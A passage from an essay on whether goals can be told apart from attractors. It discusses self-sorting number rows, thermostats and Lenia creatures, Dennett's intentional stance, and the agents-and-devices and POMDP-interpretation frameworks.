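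The team measured progress by "sortedness", roughly the share of numbers that are larger than their left neighbour. Sortedness sometimes falls before it rises again, and the team scored these episodes as "delayed gratification":

delayed gratification = (rise − fall) / fall

If sortedness falls by 2 points and then rises by 3, the score is 0.5. These are the averages over 100 runs:

| Frozen numbers | Bubble | Insertion |
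|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 1.19 |

Backtracking showed no clear trend under the selection rule. Zhang and colleagues conclude that rows under the other two rules backtrack more when they contain more defects, so the backtracking isn't random. They find this remarkable because the rules have no instructions for dealing with a frozen number and no step that checks whether a swap has helped.

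However, the score doesn't measure how often or how far a row goes backwards. It would also go up if the falls became smaller while the rises stayed the same.

Rows also backtrack when nothing is frozen, as an example under the bubble rule shows. In the row 2, 4, 1, 3, only one number is smaller than its left neighbour. Swapping the 4 and the 1 gives 2, 1, 4, 3, where two numbers are. Two more swaps sort the row. Sortedness fell after the first swap because it compares only neighbours. If we instead count every pair in the wrong order, however far apart, the count falls from three to zero over the three swaps, because swapping two neighbours that are in the wrong order always lowers it by exactly one. By this measure, a row under the bubble or insertion rule never moves away from its goal, with or without frozen numbers.

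These two rules also can't get a number past an immovable one, because they swap only neighbours. The numbers on each side end up sorted, usually with one error on either side of the frozen number. If the frozen number's value and position are random, this should produce 1.90 errors on average, and Zhang and colleagues measured 1.91 for the bubble rule. Such a row is about 98% sorted by their measure. But if the frozen number is in the middle, about half of the large numbers are stuck on the wrong side, much like the filings against the card.

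Under the selection rule, numbers can jump over the frozen one. The measured average was 1.0 errors, and even a perfect detour usually leaves one, because the frozen number itself is in the wrong place. This is the only rule that gets around an immovable obstacle, but delayed gratification showed no clear trend under it. The detour also looks like a by-product, since a number that can't take one position tries the next even when nothing is frozen.

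Mixed rows provide another example of a by-product that could be mistaken for a goal. When some numbers followed the bubble rule and others the selection rule, numbers with the same rule tended to gather, although no number can detect which rule another follows. The share of numbers with a neighbour of the same kind peaked at 0.72, compared with 0.65 in a control where both groups followed the same rule. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the difference in speed between the rules can explain the gathering.

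They accept that everything in the row follows from its rules, and point out that animal behaviour must likewise be consistent with physics. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a by-product can never be a real detour. But it doesn't help separate goals from attractors, because they define a goal as any end state that a system can to some extent reach despite obstacles, and by that definition the ball in the bowl has a goal.

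### A basin with the dial and the wall inside it

The two tests change a dial or a wall that we have so far left out of the state. In the discussion under *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, one commenter notes that we can always enlarge the state space until it includes the experimenter. Including a thermostat's dial is enough to see what happens. Let s be the set point and T the temperature of a well-insulated room:

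dT/dt = 0.9(s − T)

ds/dt = 0

The state is now the pair (s, T). Every state in which T equals s is at rest, so the attractor is a line, like the bottom of the level gutter. Turning the dial from 20 to 22 pushes the state off the line, and it returns at a different point. So in the larger space, retargeting is just a perturbation of a system with a neutral direction. A goal-guided automaton with ten emojis has at least ten attractors, one for each setting.

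A basin of attraction can also produce what looks like a detour. When a log falls across a stream, the water rises behind it, spills round the end and still reaches the sea, along a path it may never have taken before. Whether a successful path includes a detour also depends on how we measure distance. If we count the steps left before arrival, the distance falls by one at every step, so neither Romeo nor the sorting row ever moves away from the target.

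But the same description also applies to people. Romeo's body obeys the laws of physics, so a single point moving along a trajectory in a large enough state space can represent Romeo, Juliet and the wall together. If fitting that description ruled out having a goal, people wouldn't have goals either.

The remaining difference is in how the larger basin is structured. Changing one number on the thermostat makes the room settle at a new temperature, without anyone heating or cooling the air directly. In the goal-guided automaton, changing one number redirects thousands of others. With the tray of bowls, someone has to carry the ball to another bowl. These systems differ in their degree of leverage. Even the tilting dish has a little. Krakovna and Kumar find retargetability hard to distinguish from duality, and leverage as great as the thermostat's or the automaton's does seem to require a small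 part that directs the rest.

Combining the two tests would separate more cases than either alone. An experimenter would change the target, block the way to the new one, and check whether the system finds another route to it. The stream gets around the log, but nobody can change its target to the hilltop. The ball in the tilted dish rolls toward the new lowest point, but a ridge still stops it. A row under the bubble rule will sort in descending order if someone reverses its comparisons, but no number can get past an immovable one. Flint's robot should pass the combined test if it is intelligent enough to lift the ball over barriers. The goal-guided salamander can change direction, but nobody seems to have tested it with a wall in its way.

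The maze experiment by Cvjetko and colleagues comes closest to the combined test. A person gives the steering program one direction after another, and the creature often gets between the walls, although it sometimes falls apart when it touches one. The program receives only the grid that the creature lives on, with no map of the maze. It turns the creature, but the person chooses the destination and plans the route.

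## Whether describing the pattern by a goal helps to predict it

Chess players predict an opponent's moves by asking what the opponent wants and knows, without considering the opponent's neurons. The philosopher Daniel Dennett built a theory of beliefs and desires on this habit. On this theory, we need to find out whether ascribing a goal to the lizard helps us predict what it does, rather than look for a goal inside it.

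### Three ways to predict

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three strategies for prediction, called stances:

- From the physical stance, we work out what a thing will do from its material, its present state and the laws of physics. Cooks do this when they predict what will happen to a pot left on the burner.
- From the design stance, we ignore the material and assume that the thing does what its design is for. Anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its setting, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.
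- From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, then predict that it will act accordingly.

The intentional stance allows quick predictions, but Dennett notes in an earlier paper, *Intentional Systems*, that only the physical stance can predict a malfunction. Describing an Orbium as wanting to keep its shape does not help to predict that a small occlusion at the centre of its front edge will kill it.

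Dennett counts any system as a believer if the intentional stance yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour. A thermostat qualifies, at least as an extreme case, because we can predict that it will turn off the boiler once it "believes" the room is warm enough. Dennett excludes a lectern, even though it stays put, as we would predict if it believed it was at the centre of the civilized world and wanted to stay there. His reason is that we already knew the lectern would do nothing, and chose the belief and the desire to fit.

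The thermostat's beliefs have very little content, because the same internal state would be about water or speed instead of heat if someone connected it to a water tank or a train. Dennett imagines giving it the ability to see people shivering, some facts about geography and the task of buying its own fuel. Each addition makes it harder to find another job the system could do equally well, until it makes sense to say it has beliefs about heat and this particular room.

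The Orbium is at the same end of this range as the thermostat. Its cells respond only to a changed average, whereas "fear of the unknown" suggests a belief that information is missing.

### What makes a pattern real

If a goal is a pattern that an observer finds in behaviour, the observer might be imagining it. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) answers this worry with a picture made of 900 black or white dots. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If it shows five black bars with a few stray dots, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

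We can shorten the description further by leaving out the list of exceptions. "Bars with 25% noise" is very short, but it gets some dots wrong. Whether the shorter description is worth the errors depends on how dangerous they are and how much work it would take to avoid them.

Dennett then applies this to Conway's Game of Life. From the physical stance, prediction is perfect, since there is one rule and nothing is hidden. Even so, people who study Life soon start talking about gliders and eaters, and predict what these will do without computing each cell. They accept a small risk that stray debris will spoil the prediction. Dennett quotes a description of an eater that loses a piece in a collision and then "repairs itself".

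In Dennett's account, this talk of repair belongs to the design level. He brings in beliefs and desires only for a far larger pattern, a general-purpose computer built from gliders and eaters and programmed to play chess against itself. He cites an estimate that a machine of this general kind would need about 10 trillion cells, enough to fill a screen 3 km across. Someone who recognized the pattern as a chess player could work out its likely next move in their head instead of computing trillions of cells through a few hundred thousand steps.

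The lizard's repairs also seem to belong on the design level. The rule "erased parts grow back" predicts what a lizard trained on wounds will do, with almost no computation. Adding "because it wants to be whole" would be worthwhile if it led to further correct predictions, such as that the lizard would grow around a barrier to rebuild its tail, but nobody has shown that the addition does this. "It returns to its attractor" is just as short and gives the same prediction about wounds.

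Dennett also allows two real patterns in the same behaviour. Suppose one observer says the blue gecko aims to be a gecko of either colour, and another says it aims to stay blue until a signal triggers a change. The second description predicts more, but it fails when the wounded gecko grows back green. One failure doesn't refute it, because every such description gets some cases wrong. If both predicted well over many trials but erred in different cases, Dennett would say that no deeper fact determines which goal the gecko has.

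### An observer who knows the rule

Anyone who has the update rule can compute every cell of the lizard without mentioning goals. Dennett considers a version of this objection about people, raised by the philosopher Robert Nozick. In it, Martians are so good at physics that they can predict the stock market particle by particle. If they never need to mention beliefs, perhaps people have beliefs only from the point of view of less clever observers.

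Dennett replies that the Martians would miss something objective. When a broker phones in an order for 500 shares, the Martians can predict every movement of the broker's fingers and vocal cords. But the broker could have moved differently, or a different broker could have placed the order, and the market would have responded in much the same way. If the Martians compute only what actually happens, they don't learn which differences would have changed the market's response.

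Predicting by a goal also saves computation. Dennett grants that physical predictions are more accurate, but they usually take too much work to be practical. A lizard's network performs about 8,000 multiplications for each cell at each step, so following a grid of 40 by 40 cells for 80 steps takes about a billion. Predicting that the pattern will look like a lizard again requires none of these multiplications.

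Someone can also know a rule without knowing what follows from it. Cool and colleagues had the complete rules for their four creatures, but they had to run the creatures to find out whether they would turn away from occluded regions. They list among the limits of their study that nobody can predict this from a rule alone.

Dennett's reply therefore works against the claim that the rule makes every higher-level description pointless, but it is less successful as a defence of goals. An observer who computes one lizard at a time would miss that thousands of different wounds lead to the same picture, which is a fact about a basin of attraction. We can describe that picture without mentioning beliefs or desires, whereas the many ways of ordering shares have little in common except what the broker believes and wants.

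### Eighteen turns out of twenty

An invented example shows how the trade between accuracy and cost works. Suppose that a Lenia creature meets an occluded region 20 times and turns away from it 18 times. Here are three hypotheses, with the probability that each gives to this exact series of turns:

| Hypothesis | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| It turns either way at random | 0.5^20 | 0.00000095 |
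| Its goal is to avoid the region, and it turns away 90% of the time | 0.9^18 × 0.1^2 | 0.0015 |
| It follows the exact update rule, which gives every turn correctly | 1^20 | 1 |

The goal hypothesis beats the coin flip by about 1,570 to 1, and the exact rule beats the goal hypothesis by about 670 to 1.

These odds don't account for the length of each hypothesis's description. A common correction halves a hypothesis's initial odds for every extra bit in its description. About 9.4 extra bits (log₂ 670) would cancel odds of 670 to 1 in favor of the exact rule, so the goal hypothesis is more probable if the exact rule takes more than 9.4 extra bits to describe. A single typed character usually takes 8 bits, so after 20 encounters the goal hypothesis would be more probable than almost any realistic rule.

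Whether the exact rule or the goal hypothesis gives the shorter total description depends partly on how long we watch, and longer observation favors the rule. Under the goal hypothesis, each encounter takes about 0.47 bits to record on average, because it doesn't predict which turns will be the exceptions. If the rule and the creature's starting cells took 1,600 more bits to describe than the goal hypothesis, the rule would give the shorter total after about 3,400 encounters.

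A simple reflex is a more serious alternative to the goal. The rule "it turns away from the disturbed side 90% of the time" gives the series the same probability as the goal does, 0.0015. Because both predict the same turns, more encounters of the same kind cannot distinguish them. That would take situations where their predictions differ, such as a region that disturbs the creature strongly but does it no harm.

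### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this kind of comparison into a general method. They describe a device directly, by how it responds to each situation. They describe an agent by what it is trying to achieve and work out its responses from that. Starting from even odds, they calculate

P(agent) = A / (A + D)

A is the probability that the agent descriptions give to the observed actions, averaged over the possible goals. D is the corresponding average for the device descriptions.

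They also avoid an unfairness in the example above, where the figure of 90% came from the same data that it was meant to predict. Instead of choosing one success rate, they average over all rates from 0 to 100%. For 18 successes in 20 two-way choices, this gives

1 / (21 × 190) = 1/3,990

where 190 is the number of ways to place two failures among 20 encounters. The goal hypothesis now beats the coin flip by only about 260 to 1. The exact rule beats the goal hypothesis by 3,990 to 1, which is worth about 12 bits.

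Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the four balloons. The possible devices chose each move from the previous move and whatever was in front, which allows about 280 trillion different tables of responses. The odds below follow from their results:

| What the triangle did | Better description | Odds |
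|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have done | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Turned whenever it faced a wall | Device | At least 30 million to 1 |
| Made 100 random moves | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The triangle that turned at walls is the case most like a Lenia creature moving among occluded regions. Orseau and colleagues note that we may be tempted to say it wants to avoid walls, but less so once we know the simple rule it follows. Avoiding walls was not one of the four goals they tested, so the huge odds show only that a reflex explains the path better than a wish to reach a balloon does. If they had included avoiding walls, the odds would have been much closer. They put the thermostat on a "knife edge" between reflex and goal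 because "heat the room when it is too cold" is about as simple as "keep the room near the set temperature".

The choice of hypotheses can reverse the result. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. The device description fit this path better if an agent had to keep the same goal throughout, but the agent description fit much better if agents could occasionally switch goals.

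A purely reactive system can still be simpler to describe by a goal than by its mechanism. Orseau and colleagues give the example of a network from AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network plays well without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it is mostly a long list of numbers, whereas the description "it wants to win" is very short.

The lizard is a similar case. Its rule has 8,000 parameters, which take 256,000 bits to write down at 32 bits each, while an exact picture of the lizard takes 51,200 bits. The description "it aims at this picture" is therefore about a fifth as long as the rule, before any compression. But the picture predicts only how the lizard will end up looking, not its hidden channels or the steps it takes to get there. The description would also be just as short if we called the picture an attractor instead of a goal.

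The method also needs to penalize computing time, which matters most to Dennett's limited observer. If only the length of a description counts, describing an agent as a device adds at most a fixed length, that of a program that turns goals into actions. If time counts too, but only the device description is penalized for its calculations and the agent's planning is ignored, almost everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by penalizing goals more, for example by doubling the penalty for their length. The right penalty is a matter of judgement, and a result as close as the thermostat's could depend on it.

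### Beliefs that have to fit together

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, don't compare predictions. They assume that we already know how a system works and ask whether we can consistently interpret its workings as rational. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which someone has to act for reward without seeing the full state of the world. A system counts as solving one if an interpretation meets three conditions:

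1. Each internal state stands for a belief, which is a set of probabilities for the hidden states of the world.
2. When an input arrives, the system moves to an internal state that stands for the correctly updated belief. Bayes' rule determines the update from the old belief, the action, the input and a model of how the world works.
3. The system's output is the action that earns the most reward on average, according to its current belief.

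A system can meet all three conditions even if its model of the world is entirely wrong, because the conditions require its beliefs to be consistent, not correct.

Even a machine that remembers only which side was last disturbed, and always turns the other way, can meet the conditions. Suppose its model is that danger appears on a random side at every step and always disturbs that side. Then each internal state represents certainty about where the danger is, every update is correct, and turning away is the best action if safety earns the reward. But we could equally suppose that food appears opposite every disturbance and that reaching food earns the reward. The same behavior is then the best way to reach food, so we can't use the conditions to determine whether the machine is avoiding anything.

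The conditions are also difficult to apply to a Lenia creature. Biehl and Virgo start with a machine whose inputs and outputs are already separate from its inner state, but Lenia's rule doesn't define such a boundary for a creature. Cool and colleagues point out that nothing fixes in advance where a creature begins and ends.

Later work makes the range of possible interpretations clearer. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) pairs an imagined environment with a success signal, and counts a system as rational for that pair if it maximizes the chance of at least one success. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), gives the mathematics. Both papers consider only outward behaviour, unlike Biehl and Virgo's work.

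They prove that every system has at least one interpretation of this kind, though it may be trivial. For example, if success is certain whatever the system does, then anything it does is rational. They also prove that a system is uniquely optimal under some description in terms of goals and beliefs if and only if it is deterministic, though limits on memory can change this. Unique optimality would be a strange test for goals, because Lenia's creatures would pass and the lizard would fail unless someone turned off the random draw that decides which cells update.

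One result does fit ordinary goal-seeking. McGregor and colleagues show that we can always interpret a rational system as updating its beliefs on the assumption that it hasn't succeeded yet, even if it has. This makes sense for a system that needs to succeed only once and can't tell whether it has, because its actions matter only if it hasn't. For the same reason, a castaway who doesn't know whether anyone has seen the smoke keeps the fire going.

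Kenton and colleagues (2022) propose a causal test that is harder to pass by relabelling: whether a system would adapt its behaviour if its actions had different effects. If someone replaces a thermostat's heater with a cooler, the thermostat will keep switching the cooler on when the room is too cold. But if its designer had known about the cooler, they would have wired the thermostat the opposite way. The result therefore depends on whether we test the thermostat alone or together with the process that made it. Biehl and Virgo leave a system's creation out of their definition, which they contrast with another recent definition that takes creation into account.

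An Orbium on its own seems to fail the causal test. If turning left began to put it in danger, the same disturbance would still turn it left, because its rule would not have changed. Hamon and colleagues' search for creatures that survive obstacles might pass, since it could have found different rules if the obstacles had been different. That would show adaptation in the search, not in any creature it found.

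### One continuum or several kinds

Michael Levin, a biologist who worked on both the Lenia study and the study of self-sorting numbers, favours describing a very wide range of systems in terms of goals. On this view, cells, tissues, animals and artificial patterns belong on one continuum. For Cool and colleagues, the main question is how competent a system is at forming and pursuing goals, regardless of what it is made of.

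The case for describing a pattern by a goal is largely practical. Biologists who think of a tissue as aiming at a shape may look for a way to change its aim, instead of trying to control every cell. Goal language also helped to suggest an experiment with Lenia. Cool and colleagues asked where Lenia creatures fall on the continuum, which led them to hide parts of the grid and discover how the creatures turn. But they explain the turning by basins and neutral directions, which are concepts from dynamical systems theory, and they say that it involves no explicit representation of danger.

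In a 2025 critique in the *Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, the philosopher James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne call biological agency "a concept without a research program", according to Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* They argue that talk of agency either renames something biologists already study or invokes a vague power of the whole organism that explains nothing. They consider it circular to say that an organism did something "because of its agency". DiFrisco accepts that organisms are goal-directed in the sense that natural selection has adapted them to achieve certain things, but not that they devise their own goals.

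Their targets include work by the biologist Sonia Sultan and colleagues. Sultan replies that they have misunderstood it, and that agency in this sense is a physical capacity that biologists can test for and that involves no conscious desire. Okasha, also interviewed for the article, distinguishes real agents from organisms that behave as if they were agents, and suspects that "agency" is often a fancy word for plasticity, the ability to respond in different ways.

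The objection about circularity also applies to Levin's continuum. "The creature turned because it was avoiding danger" explains nothing if the turn is our only evidence of avoidance. The explanation is not circular if we infer the goal from the first 20 encounters and it correctly predicts what happens in a different kind of encounter. Describing the pattern by a goal therefore meets the objection only if we use the goal to make predictions in advance that could easily turn out to be wrong.

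A deeper disagreement is over what a successful prediction would establish. DiFrisco regards talk of an organism's decisions as a convenient, compact way to refer to a mechanism. Dennett could accept almost all of that, but holds that a compact description that predicts well refers to something real, including a real cause. In Dennett's example, a restaurant sign reading "Free Lunch" would draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. The meaning of the sign to passers-by predicts the size of the crowd better than the sign's colour or lettering does. No one has yet found a comparable case for the lizard or the Orbium, in which the goal predicts a difference that the attractor does not.

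### How far ahead a system's model reaches

Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, object that a single continuum leaves out differences in kind. They agree that talk of purpose can be useful, but want a criterion that separates planning from merely tending towards an end. They propose temporal depth, which is how far a system's model extends into the future and whether it includes the results of the system's own possible actions.

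They state it in terms of the free energy principle, a theory that interprets self-organizing systems as reducing a quantity F:

F = −log P(o|m) + KL[Q(s) || P(s|o, m)]

The first term measures how surprising an observation o is according to the system's model m. The second measures how far the system's guess Q about the hidden causes s is from the best possible guess. Many systems can be seen as reducing F in the present. Planners also reduce the F they expect in the future, which requires comparing the results of different actions.

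A cup of tea cools towards the temperature of the room. Beni and Friston allow that this is goal-directed in a basic sense, but the rate of cooling depends only on the present difference in temperature and involves no model. Someone who adds cold milk to avoid a burnt tongue has compared possible futures, and so has someone who first takes a careful sip, accepting a small risk to learn how hot the tea is. Evolution is like the cooling tea in this respect, since natural selection works on present differences without foresight.

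Lenia's rule looks much like the tea's because it is memoryless, meaning that the next grid depends only on the present one. A pattern under a memoryless rule can still have temporal depth, because its present state can contain records of the past and calculations about the future. The chess player that Dennett imagines in the Game of Life would also run on a memoryless rule, and its program could compare many possible moves. But to have temporal depth, a pattern needs some internal arrangement that models what its actions would lead to.

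Nobody has found an internal model of the future in an Orbium or a lizard. The Orbium turns before contact because its cells respond to values some distance away, not because it predicts the contact. The lizard's 12 hidden channels leave more room for a model, but repairing a wound doesn't seem to need one.

Testing for temporal depth and testing for prediction can also lead to different conclusions about whether a system has a goal. By Orseau and colleagues' method, the Go-playing network is a strong candidate for having one because "it wants to win" is such a simple way to predict its moves. But if the network only reacts, it has no more temporal depth than the tea. People who agree about every move it makes can therefore disagree about whether it is goal-directed, depending on whether they judge by prediction or require planning.

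Researchers could test a Lenia creature for both avoidance and temporal depth (sensitivity to later effects) by making it choose between a strong but harmless disturbance and a faint but fatal one. A single correct turn would be weak evidence, because a reflex could produce it by chance. But if the creature chose correctly across hundreds of different arrangements, explaining its turns as reflexes might take a longer description than explaining them by the goal of avoiding fatal disturbances.
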